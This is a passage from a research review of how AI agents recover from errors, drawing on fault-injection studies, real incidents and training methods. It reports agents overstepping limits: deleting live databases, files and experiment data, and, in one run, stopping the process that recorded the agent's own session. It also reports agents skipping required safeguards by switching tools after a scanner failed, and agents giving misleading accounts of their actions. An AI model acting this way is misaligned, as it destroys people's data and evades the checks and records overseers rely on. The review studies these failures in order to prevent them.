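
Limiting the number of steps would prevent some of this harm, but it would also cut short many successful runs. Affected runs were longer on average, so Jha and colleagues calculated what would have happened if every run had stopped at a fixed point. A limit of three steps would have prevented 69.8% of the meltdowns but cut short 49.8% of the successful clean runs. A limit of ten would have prevented 20.0% and cut short 10.6%. They didn't test giving agents a tool for handing the task back, which greatly reduced pointless persistence in *Knowing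 When to Stop*. The Claude pilot tested the opposite, a mode in which the agent keeps working until it reaches its goal. Medium- and high-severity behaviours rose from 39 in 40 ordinary runs to 52 in 40 runs with this mode.

### Replacement routes that drop a safeguard

An agent can also do harm by successfully working around an error. Suppose a company requires its sales agent to scan every report for personal data before uploading it. The scanner fails, so the agent uploads the report with a different tool. The task looks complete, but nobody has checked the report for personal data.

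Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, measured how often this happens. They gave seven models 12 tasks that each required a protection, such as backing up a file before changing it, scanning a file before uploading it, or checking access rights before querying a database. They ran the tasks without faults, with faults at random points, and with faults in the protective service itself. They judged whether a run had kept its protection from the actual files, uploads and queries, not from what the agent reported.

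| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Acted without the required protection | Dropped the protection after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 251 | 33.5% | – |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 3.6% |
| Faults in the protective service | 249 | 49.4% | 16.5% |

Faults in the protective service made agents more likely to act without protection, but agents also did this in a third of the runs where nothing failed. In the last row, only 41 of the 123 runs that lost protection lost it after a fault, so recovery can't be blamed for most of the unsafe runs.

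The 16.5% may understate the risk for agents that try to follow the rules, because an agent that never calls the scanner can't encounter its failure. If none of the other 82 unprotected runs encountered the fault, 41 of the remaining 167, about a quarter, dropped their protection after it.

Faults in the protective service raised the rate of unprotected actions by 58.3 percentage points for Qwen Plus and 22.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with clean runs. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but in 25 of its 36 runs it had none from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept its protection in all 36 runs. Measuring only behaviour after faults would have made GPT-4.1 mini look as safe as DeepSeek Flash.

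The two studies differ widely on how concentrated unsafe behaviour is in recovery. If one run in ten has an error, the rates in *Agent Meltdowns* imply that those runs would account for 97% of all runs with unsafe behaviour. That is 9.7 times their share of all runs, out of a possible 10. At the rates Ma and colleagues found for faults in the protective service, they would account for 14%, or 1.4 times their share. For random faults, the figure would be only 1.1 times.

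Much of this difference comes from the clean runs. Ma and colleagues' tasks always included a rule that the agent could break, whether or not anything failed, so their clean runs are a better baseline for judging whether recovery is more dangerous than ordinary work. Their results suggest that recovery is more dangerous for some models, but by much less than *Agent Meltdowns* would imply. But the study doesn't estimate how often agents break rules during recovery in everyday use. Ma and colleagues studied an attacker who deliberately disrupts the protective service, and most of their models date from 2024 or 2025.

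Unclear error messages don't seem to be the main cause. In a second experiment with four models, agents dropped their protection at similar rates whether the service reported that it had failed (30%), that it had not finished (31%) or that its status was unknown (34%). In 68 runs, the agent continued with an unprotected action after a verification tool had confirmed that the protection was missing. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped its protection more often when failures were repeated, in 7 of 36 runs when the service failed once and in 20 of 36 when it failed three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend.

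These failures are easy to miss because the agent usually completes the task. In the first experiment, 39 of the 50 runs that dropped a protection after a fault completed the task, as did 284 of 314 in the second. A benchmark that checked only whether the file had arrived would count these runs as successful recoveries.

The harness can prevent such actions with a gate that refuses any sensitive step whose protection is missing. In a third experiment, Ma and colleagues recorded no loss of protection in 576 runs with such a gate, as expected if it was built correctly. But an agent that can't get past the gate may not finish. With faults in the protective service, GPT-4o mini completed 26% of tasks when the gate only blocked it, and 64% when it was also told which condition was missing and how to meet it. The permitted tools were the same in both cases, so without the explanation the agent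 had often failed to find a safe route that was available.

### Three incidents

Neither experiment involved the loss of anything valuable, so they can't show whether the most serious failures happen during recovery. Real incidents can at least reveal whether an error preceded such a failure.

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the Cursor editor deleted the database that PocketOS's customers relied on, in nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the live data. The agent used an access token that Crane had created for another purpose.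 He had not known how much the token allowed.

The deletion was therefore the agent's attempt to repair an earlier error. Railway, which hosted the database, gives a similar explanation. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated.

But Abdelwahab's description also shows how much the surrounding software contributed. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used an older interface that deleted data immediately. The command would have done the same damage if the agent had run it during ordinary work.

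Crane's first account also made the lasting damage look worse than it was. At the time, the company had restored a three-month-old backup. Railway recovered the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

The second incident happened in February 2026, when an agent in Claude Code destroyed the systems behind an online course platform, according to *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata). Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what exists. That file was still on an old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build duplicates.

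Grigorev stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. During the clean-up, he gave it an archive from the old computer. The agent replaced the current state file with the archived one, which listed the live platform, and then used Terraform to destroy everything on the list. This took down the platform and its database, which held two and a half years of students' work. Amazon Web Services restored the data about 24 hours later.

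This incident also began with an error, and the worst damage came during the repair, but the original mistake was Grigorev's. Fortune (2026) likewise traces the incident to a setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev had rejected the agent's advice to keep the new project separate from the live platform, saw its plan to use Terraform for the deletion, and let it continue. Grigorev accepts the blame for relying too heavily on the agent and not testing the backups.

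In the third case, from November 2026, University of Chicago law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, which Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes to a version history that Claude couldn't reach. Claude blamed its own carelessness. As reported, this was an ordinary mistake with serious consequences, because no error is described between the request and the deletion, though one may have gone unreported.

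Agents' own explanations can't settle such questions. Crane's agent wrote a long "confession" listing the rules it had broken, but a model writes text like this afterwards, in response to a question, and it may not describe what led to the action. Fortune (2025) quotes a user of Replit's coding agent who regretted trusting what it had said about deleting a database, because that turned out to be wrong.

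### Why incident reports can't provide a rate

An error came first in two of these three cases, but the cases were chosen to illustrate different causes, so we can't infer from them how often an error comes first. A larger collection wouldn't solve the problem. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the security software company Cyera, gathers 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Such damage has therefore happened many times, but we can't calculate how often it happens because nobody knows how many agent runs the cases came from.

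Like the 92% figure, even a complete list of disasters would leave out runs that hit an error and ended safely, which rarely make the news. Around 70% of disasters would follow an error even if errors had no effect on risk, assuming errors are as common in agents' work generally as they were in the successful runs in *Failure as a Process*.

News coverage also favours harm that is obvious and makes a good story, such as a deleted database, over harm that may go unnoticed for years, such as a skipped security scan. Some widely reported cases are hard to check. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that Claude Code deleted more than 48,000 files in 103 seconds, but the source was a Reddit post that no longer exists.

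Incident summaries can omit the details that show an agent was recovering from an error. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which an AI system wrote, attributes the deletion to "misinterpreting a routine task" and leaves out the credential mismatch. The AI Incident Database describes the deletion as happening during a staging task. A researcher working from these summaries would probably classify the PocketOS incident as a failure during ordinary work, although by Crane's own account it happened during recovery.

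Companies that run agents on a large scale are better placed to measure the rate, because their logs include the uneventful runs. They could take a random sample of runs and compare how often those with and without errors ended in an unauthorised or destructive action. Very serious incidents would be rare in such a sample, so the companies would also need to count near misses, such as deletions that a permission check blocked.

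## Where failures begin in long runs without injected faults

When testers inject faults, they decide how often an agent meets one, so their results can show how an agent copes with an error but not how often errors decide the outcome of ordinary work. To study that, researchers have to read runs without injected faults. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) read 2,518 such runs for *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*.

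Of these runs, 1,851 came from TerminalBench, where agents complete tasks at a command line, and 565 came from versions of SWE-bench, where they fix problems in real software. The other 102 involved analysing biological data. The study calls the TerminalBench tasks "computer use", but "terminal tasks" is clearer because the agents typed commands and did not click through windows. Most runs used models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

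### What counted as a mistake

A step counted as a mistake if the agent made a decision that changed something, the decision was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it led away from a solution. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step was the first mistake.

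The annotators judged only the agent's thoughts and actions, not what its tools returned, so the study provides a lot of evidence about agents' own mistakes but little about faults in their tools.

A language model then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the coding and terminal runs into ten families, using a list of 88 types, of which 78 occurred. It also labeled each mistake as new or as following from an earlier one. A second model's labels matched the first's fairly well on the family (kappa 0.66) and on whether the mistake was new (0.64), but poorly on the exact type (0.30), so only the broad categories are reliable.

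### Failures often start with a wrong belief or plan

| Family of mistake | Share of all mistakes | Share of the family that was new |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, such as invalid or repeated commands | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning, such as a strategy that can't work | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning, such as a false assumption | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment, such as assuming the wrong software version | 6.9% | 75% |
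| Six other families | 13.2% | about 45% |

Faulty actions were the most common mistakes, but about two thirds of them followed from an earlier mistake by the agent. Suppose the sales agent wrongly believes that the database stores sales by week, and so sends five queries that the database rejects. A simple count would show five invalid queries and one false belief, although correcting the belief would have prevented all five invalid queries.

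Reasoning and planning accounted for 46% of first mistakes, and actions for 24%. This is evidence against the idea that agents fail mainly when responding to errors, because many runs went wrong before there was any error to respond to. But 46% is not a majority, and faulty actions make up about a third of all new mistakes.

A different way of classifying failures gives partly different results. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) examined 170 failed runs on tasks that included customer service, cloud incidents, and web and file work. In each run, they marked the first failure from which the agent never recovered and assigned it one of nine causes. An invalid tool call was the cause in only one run, which fits the finding that such calls are mostly consequences of earlier errors. The most common cause, in about 31% of runs, was misinterpreting a tool's output.

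Misread output was rare in the other study, where the whole perception family made up 1.5% of mistakes. Much of the difference probably comes from the definitions. If the sales agent receives half the rows and treats them as complete, Barke and colleagues could count this as misread output, and Rahman and colleagues as a false assumption, which falls under reasoning. Under either label, the agent has failed to notice an implicit fault, so some failures that "start in reasoning" may be failures at the first stage of recovery.

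*AgentRx* also gives a rough idea of how often outside problems cause failures. Connection failures caused 8 of the 170 failed runs, and safety filters or access restrictions caused another 10, or 11% in total. Such problems may have contributed to more failures, since a misread error message would count under another cause. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't show how many agents met the same problems and succeeded.

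### Starting a failure and missing the chance to stop it

Rahman and colleagues counted an agent as having recovered if it made a mistake but still solved the task. Among runs with an identified first mistake, agents recovered in 30.5% and never acknowledged the mistake in their later reasoning in 38.5%. When agents did notice a mistake, an error message had usually prompted them. When there was no visible error, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

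These figures concern missed chances to stop a failure, which are separate from its origin. Suppose the sales agent queries the wrong month, gets a total a tenth of the usual figure, and emails it anyway. The failure started with the choice of month, but a quick check of the total could still have stopped it.

The study's counts make it possible to estimate what each finding means for the three claims about recovery.

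| | Solved | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an identified first mistake | 343 | 783 | 70% |
| Runs without one | 804 | 588 | 42% |

Runs with a mistake made up 45% of all runs and 57% of failures, a concentration of about 1.3 (the maximum possible was 1.8). In the coding runs alone, it was only about 1.1. Even this modest concentration is partly due to the definition of a mistake, which included only steps that led away from a solution.

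Missed chances to recover matter more for avoidable failures. If the runs with a mistake had failed at the same 42% rate as the others, there would have been about 310 fewer failures, or 22% of the total. This is a rough estimate of how many failures perfect recovery could have prevented. It is too high if agents made more mistakes on harder tasks, and too low if the 588 failures without an identified mistake also contained errors that a better agent would have corrected. Rahman and colleagues describe those 588 failures as building up gradually, with no single turning point.

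Neither finding shows that agents are undertrained in recovery. An agent may miss its mistake because it has had little practice checking its work, or because the false belief that caused the mistake also makes the result look right. For example, an agent that is sure it queried the correct month has less reason to doubt the total.

### How much do mistakes cause further mistakes?

In the coding runs, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In the terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Mistakes were thus roughly 11 to 14 times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one. The share of mistakes that were new, rather than the result of earlier ones, fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

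The ratios are large, but most streaks of mistakes were short. If 40.4% of wrong steps are immediately followed by another, the average streak lasts about 1.7 steps. The average for the terminal runs is about 2.4 steps.

The ratios also don't show that one mistake causes the next. Suppose 90 of 100 equally long runs are easy, with a 1% chance of a mistake at every step, and ten are hard, with a 40% chance. Suppose also that mistakes have no effect on later steps. Across all 100 runs, a step is still wrong 33% of the time after a wrong step and 3.5% of the time after a correct one, a ratio of more than nine, because most wrong steps come from the hard runs. Labelling can increase the ratio further, since an agent that adopts one bad strategy may have several steps in a row labelled wrong as it carries the strategy out.

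Long tasks would fail more often than short ones even if one mistake never led to another. If each step independently succeeds with probability p and any mistake ruins the run, a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, this falls to 50% after 69 steps. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in four areas and found that success dropped sharply beyond a certain length. A drop like this doesn't show whether early mistakes caused later ones or longer runs just had more chances to fail.

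### Tests that change the history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a task with no planning and almost no difficulty to isolate the effect of past mistakes. A model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 words. At every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added that number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of the answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong.

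Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories full of errors. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history and clearly worse after a flawed one. These results are good evidence that seeing its own mistakes can cause a model to make more, probably because models learn to continue the pattern in their context, including wrong sums.

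The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each answer, which stayed just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking models to check their previous total did not fully solve the problem, but deleting older turns helped considerably. The Qwen3 result suggests that this mechanism matters less for many current agents, although a running sum is far simpler than most agents' work. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models could maintain a counter that only went up by one, so small differences in the task matter.

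Sinha and colleagues also looked for this effect in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled it, depending on the benchmark. But they searched for runs in which an agent kept repeating earlier mistakes, which may also happen because the task is too hard for the agent.

Removing an agent's history can also remove useful information. When *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced models' earlier replies with neutral text, later results improved on average but got worse on coding tasks. In the desktop and web runs that Duan and colleagues examined, agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. The agents may have reused what worked, though some types of error may also be easier to fix.

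### Mistakes that remain in the environment

An agent's mistake can also change a file or database, and editing the conversation won't change it back. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the conversation history from the effect of the remaining error. Their agents had to fill in a grid with values they found using tools. The researchers froze 319 runs after an agent had entered a wrong value, then let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from the same point with different histories, always with the wrong value still in the grid.

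| History the model received | Next entries completed correctly |
|---|---|
| The original, including the mistake | 50% |
| Edited to show the agent entering the right value | 44% |
| The original plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| The original plus a note giving the mistake and the right value | 66% |

The edited history did harm, which suggests that the sight of a past mistake wasn't the main problem. The harm probably arose in part because the model took the entry to be finished, but more of the loss came from other entries. Apart from being truthful, the helpful note also differed from the edited history in that it came as a message from the user and said that work remained.

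In a separate test, a note that pointed out the wrong entry without giving the right value made no clear difference for these agents. A note with only the right value produced most of the gain.

The same dependence on the environment appeared in a test with everyday apps. When a change to a database had not taken effect, task success was 45% with an accurate history and 28% with a false success message. When the change had taken effect, task success was 49% with an accurate history and 38% with a false failure message. The true and false messages also differed in detail, which may account for some of the effect.

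Together, these experiments suggest that part of the 11- to 14-fold increase is causal. They can't show how large that part is, because neither measured how much harder the runs with mistakes were to begin with.

### Why coding agents recover more often

Coding agents missed most of their mistakes but usually solved the task, while agents on terminal tasks noticed most of theirs and usually failed.

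| | Coding | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake never acknowledged | 76% | about 25% |
| Task solved after a first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Task solved with no identified mistake | about 77% | about 51% |

Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback. A failing software test shows a coding agent that something is wrong, and a passing test confirms the repair. Agents working in a terminal see many error messages, which may explain why they notice their mistakes. But an error message from one command doesn't show how to complete the task or whether the result is right.

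Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery within either type of task. In runs where a judge could assess whether they had noticed, coding agents solved 76% of tasks either way. Terminal agents solved 18% after noticing and 16% otherwise. When the two types are combined, agents that noticed a mistake appear to recover only about half as often as those that didn't. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it arises because most of the noticed mistakes came from terminal tasks, which agents rarely solved after any mistake.

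The feedback explanation is plausible, but the study didn't compare agents on the same tasks with and without feedback. If failing tests had prompted most of the repairs, coding agents should have acknowledged more than 24% of their mistakes. Some mistakes may have been mild enough for ordinary work to correct. Terminal tasks were also harder, since agents failed about half of them even when no mistake was identified. Rahman and colleagues describe the contrast between task types as directional.

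The result also does not apply to every agent that operates a computer. Duan and colleagues found that agents using a graphical interface corrected 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks, typically within two steps, and 32.8% on web tasks, typically within three. Both rates are higher than 19%, but they count corrected errors whether or not the agent went on to solve the task.

Rahman and colleagues released 1,423 of the labelled runs as a benchmark, TRAVERSE, to test whether another model can find mistakes that an agent misses. Six large models tried to identify the first mistake, and the best found the exact step in 26.8% of failed coding runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. The models were much better at recognising that a run contained a mistake somewhere.

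A small model called Scout, which the researchers trained on such labels, did better at locating mistakes. When it chose the best of several finished attempts at each task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The gains came from rejecting bad attempts, so the agents didn't recover from errors any more often.

### Damage in runs that solved the task

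Even among the 1,147 runs that solved their task, between 3 and 14 (0.3% to 1.2%) included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged the runs. In one, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. In another, an agent stopped the process that was recording its own session.

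The disk-space case began with an explicit fault, and the damage came from the agent's attempt to get past it. The study doesn't report how many of the other cases began this way. Across all runs, solved and failed, the main judge found 65 unsafe actions, most often overwriting files, deleting data or destroying databases. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible.

In 54% of these cases, the step was labelled "correct". Deleting someone's experiment can free the space an agent needs. Because this doesn't lead away from a solution, it can fall outside the study's definition of a mistake. The figures for mistakes and recovery therefore leave out much of the worst behaviour in these runs.

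## Whether recovery is undertrained

Developers usually train an agent to copy good runs and then reward it for finishing tasks. Recovery may be undertrained at both stages. Good runs contain few errors, so copying them teaches the agent little about what to do after one. Rewards could teach recovery, but the agent learns least from them on tasks that it nearly always fails.

### What imitation leaves out

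Imitation learning trains a model to predict what an expert did in each situation the expert faced. For language agents, the expert is usually a stronger model, and developers tend to keep only the runs that reached the goal. Suppose the sales agent learns from 1,000 such runs, and the expert queried the right month in every one. If the agent then queries the wrong month, it has no example of how to continue and is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this mismatch between the training situations and those the model later faces "covariate shift".

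Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, found that the longer a coding agent ran, the less its situations resembled the expert's. To correct this, they let the student model start each task and switched to the expert at a random point within the first 30 turns. They trained the student only on the expert's part, and only if the run succeeded. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert took over and fixed it.

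On SWE-bench Verified, this training improved on ordinary imitation by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model solved 40.0% of the tasks. An earlier model trained to copy complete expert runs solved 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it, but its developers had reported 40.2%, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Most of the successful runs in *Failure as a Process* included a recovery, so the premise that good runs contain no errors is also too strong. A developer who keeps every successful run keeps many recoveries too. But these are recoveries from the expert's errors, and a weaker student may make different ones. Successful runs can also teach bad habits. Lauffer and colleagues found that training the student on some of its own successful runs made it much worse, because those runs contained long stretches of rereading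 the same files.

### How errors add up in theory

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out two bounds on the harm that mistakes can do. Take a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. J(π) is the trained agent's expected total cost and J(π\*) the expert's. If the agent departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets, then

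J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + εT²

For ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the extra cost is at most 0.01 × 2,500 = 25, or half of the steps.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that the bound grows with the square of T, the number of steps, because an agent that has learned only from the expert may never get back on track after an error. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and an agent that never recovers loses all T − t + 1 remaining steps. With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the expected loss is about 10.9 steps, which is within the bound of 25.

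The other bound applies if the agent's error rate is ε in the situations that the agent itself meets:

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uεT

Here u is the most steps that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 1, the increase is at most 0.5 steps. In both calculations, about 40% of runs contain an error, so the difference between 10.9 and 0.5 comes entirely from what happens after the error.

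To reach the lower bound, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, an algorithm that runs the current model, records what the expert would have done in each situation the model reached, adds those answers to the training data and trains again. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) adapts this to coding agents by mixing student and expert turns within a run, and reports gains for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

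This kind of training helps only if recovery is possible. Querying the wrong month has a small u because one more query fixes the mistake. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, u can be as large as T, and the expert can't demonstrate a recovery.

The squared growth is also a worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that plain imitation can achieve linear growth if it uses logarithmic loss, which penalises a model for giving the expert's action a low probability. Language models normally train with this loss. The proof assumes that the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, that the model uses one set of parameters for every step, and that the model can match the expert. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no method can avoid squared growth without extra assumptions. Language agents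 do use one set of parameters, but their experts choose partly at random, and a small model may be unable to match a much larger expert. The theory therefore explains how a lack of recovery examples could do disproportionate harm, but it can't establish that this happens in current agents.

### When every attempt fails

In reinforcement learning the agent attempts tasks itself, so it meets its own mistakes and earns a reward if it recovers. This ought to supply the practice that imitation lacks. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model make several attempts at the same task and gives attempt i the advantage

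Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If one of eight attempts succeeds and earns 1, it gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group.

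| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that all eight fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 1% | 92% |

A fault that lowers success from 50% to 5% therefore makes about two thirds of the groups useless for training. *Bench2Robust* reports this problem on 38% of its training tasks, where rewards did not vary until Chen and colleagues gave partial credit for completing some of the required actions.

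Reinforcement learning also can't teach an agent to handle faults that never occur during training. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that existing agent training methods rely on clear instructions and stable tools.

### PALADIN

The largest reported gain from recovery training comes from Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*. They fine-tuned four open models on more than 50,000 trajectories, 80% of which included a failure and a response to it. Gemma 3 12B's recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.86% according to the abstract, or to 89.68% according to the results table. Training accounts for only part of the rise, because when an error occurs, PALADIN also looks up the most similar of more than 55 stored failures and supplies the matching recovery action.

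| Recovery rate | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 14B | AM-Thinking V1 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.8% | 37.7% | 49.9% | 21.8% |
| Trained on successful runs | 32.8% | 33.5% | 51.4% | 49.2% |
| PALADIN training, no lookup | 61.4% | 73.3% | 81.2% | 48.6% |
| No recovery training, but a list of recovery actions | 76.3% | 81.7% | 89.9% | 63.4% |
| PALADIN training and lookup | 89.7% | 94.7% | 96.1% | 79.8% |

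For three of the models, training on successful runs did little for recovery, while PALADIN's training helped a lot, even without the lookup. Training on successful runs raised Gemma's overall task success by 34 points but its recovery rate by only 9. We would expect this pattern if recovery is undertrained. Llama is an exception, because training on successful runs alone improved its recovery as much as PALADIN's training did.

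All four models improved more when given a list of actions suited to each type of error than they did from the training. The list was prepared in advance, so the model only had to choose from it. Much of the original weakness may therefore have been a lack of information about what to do.

The tests also closely resembled the training. GPT-5 simulated the tools, wrote the recoveries used for training, and graded the results according to guidelines that described the expected recovery strategies. A model could score well by learning GPT-5's style of recovery, even if that style would not work with real tools.

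The evidence that the skill transfers to new faults is weak. Vuddanti and colleagues report recovery rates above 79% on errors absent from the stored list, but the figures for each model match the main results to the decimal place. Separate tests would be very unlikely to agree this exactly, so these are probably the same results. The paper also reports that PALADIN kept 95.2% of its recovery performance on new tools, but that is a different kind of transfer.

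### Reinforcement learning with faults

*Bench2Robust* separates the effect of training from the effect of information more clearly. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on retail customer service episodes where a retry could work, episodes where the agent had to switch tools, and episodes with no solution. They also wrote a "tool memory" for the prompt, which contained substitute tools, rules such as retrying at least once, and estimates of how often runs recovered from each error. They then tested the model on 402 new tasks.

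| | No faults | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| With training | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| With tool memory | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| With both | 63.9% | 40.8% |

Training raised success by 6.3 points when tools failed and made no real difference when they worked, so the model improved specifically at handling faults. The tool memory raised success by 16.8 points without training. Part of that gain came from updating the estimates after each test task based on whether the agent had succeeded, feedback that an agent in ordinary use often doesn't get.

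The trained skill barely transferred to other domains. Without a memory written for the new domain, training on retail tasks added 2.7 points on airline tasks, 1.5 on function calling and 0.9 on telecom support. Each trained model came from a single training run, so repeating the training might give a different gain.

*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the zero-advantage problem. The method takes a failed attempt, adds an error message that explains the mistake, and has the model make a new group of attempts from that point. Some of these are likely to succeed, so their advantages differ. Because the failures come from the current model, the training examples change as the model's mistakes change.

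On multi-turn function calling, ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 28.75% to 42.75%, and Fission-GRPO raised it to 46.75%. Fission-GRPO's recovery rate after an error was 5.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO's, and its rate of success without an error was 1.75 points higher. The errors were the agent's own mistakes, such as invalid parameters, so the result provides little evidence about recovery from tool failures.

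Much of the gain depended on the error messages. With one generic message for every mistake, accuracy was 44.0%, 1.25 points above ordinary GRPO, a difference that could be due to chance. The better messages came from a model that had access to the correct call. Annotators judged that 96 of 100 messages did not reveal the answer, but the paper's example of an acceptable message, "parameter status expects value OPEN", comes close to revealing it.

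In *Learning to Act under Noise*, up to half of the attempts at each task included a fault or a confusing user, and the difficulty increased as the model adapted. The table shows average success on six sets of tasks with such problems.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.9% | 21.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 22.1% | 27.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with added problems | 25.9% | 32.1% |

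Ordinary training produced more than half of the improvement, so it can make agents more robust. In *Bench2Robust*, however, ordinary fine-tuning changed success under faults by less than a point, but it didn't improve success without faults either, so the training may have been ineffective overall.

Training on individual corrections may not be enough for longer tasks. *ToolReflection* trained models on their own wrong tool calls together with corrections. Success rose by 25.4% and 56.2% on two sets of unfamiliar tools, but by only 4% on tasks with several steps.

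### Errors in a model's own text

Models also fail to correct mistakes that they could easily recognise. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same wrong statement, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. The "blind spot" is

1 − P(correct | own error) / P(correct | user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 models without extended reasoning was 64.5%.

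Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% with no training, so the models already had most of the knowledge they needed. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections cut its blind spot by 76.0%. Almost none of these examples were about mathematics, yet the model got better at correcting mathematical errors, which suggests it had learned a general habit of correcting itself. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

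The 64.5% figure overstates the practical effect because Tsui planted the errors. When models made their own errors and didn't correct them, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of those errors when shown them in a user's message. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest.

Corrections can also be included in pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* (2024), Ye, Xu and colleagues pretrained models on artificial maths problems in which some wrong steps were followed immediately by corrections. These models reasoned more accurately than models trained on the same amount of error-free data. But correcting a written step is much easier than restoring a database, so neither study shows that such training would help an agent repair damage.

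### Other explanations for weak recovery

Too little practice is one of four plausible explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model had too little practice | Recovery training helps more than the same amount of ordinary training, even without reminders |
| The model has the skill but doesn't use it unprompted | A reminder closes most of the gap |
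| Training rewarded apparent success | The agent presses on or hides errors that it knows about, mainly where an honest report earns nothing |
| Faults make the tasks harder | The agent does equally badly on fault-free tasks that need the same extra work |

A missing prompt explains some failures after explicit faults well. For example, explicit transient faults lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 77% to 49%, and ToolMaze's warning recovered nearly all of that loss. The extra work of recovery can't account for the drop, because adding one call of the same difficulty to a seven-call task should lower success only to about 74%.

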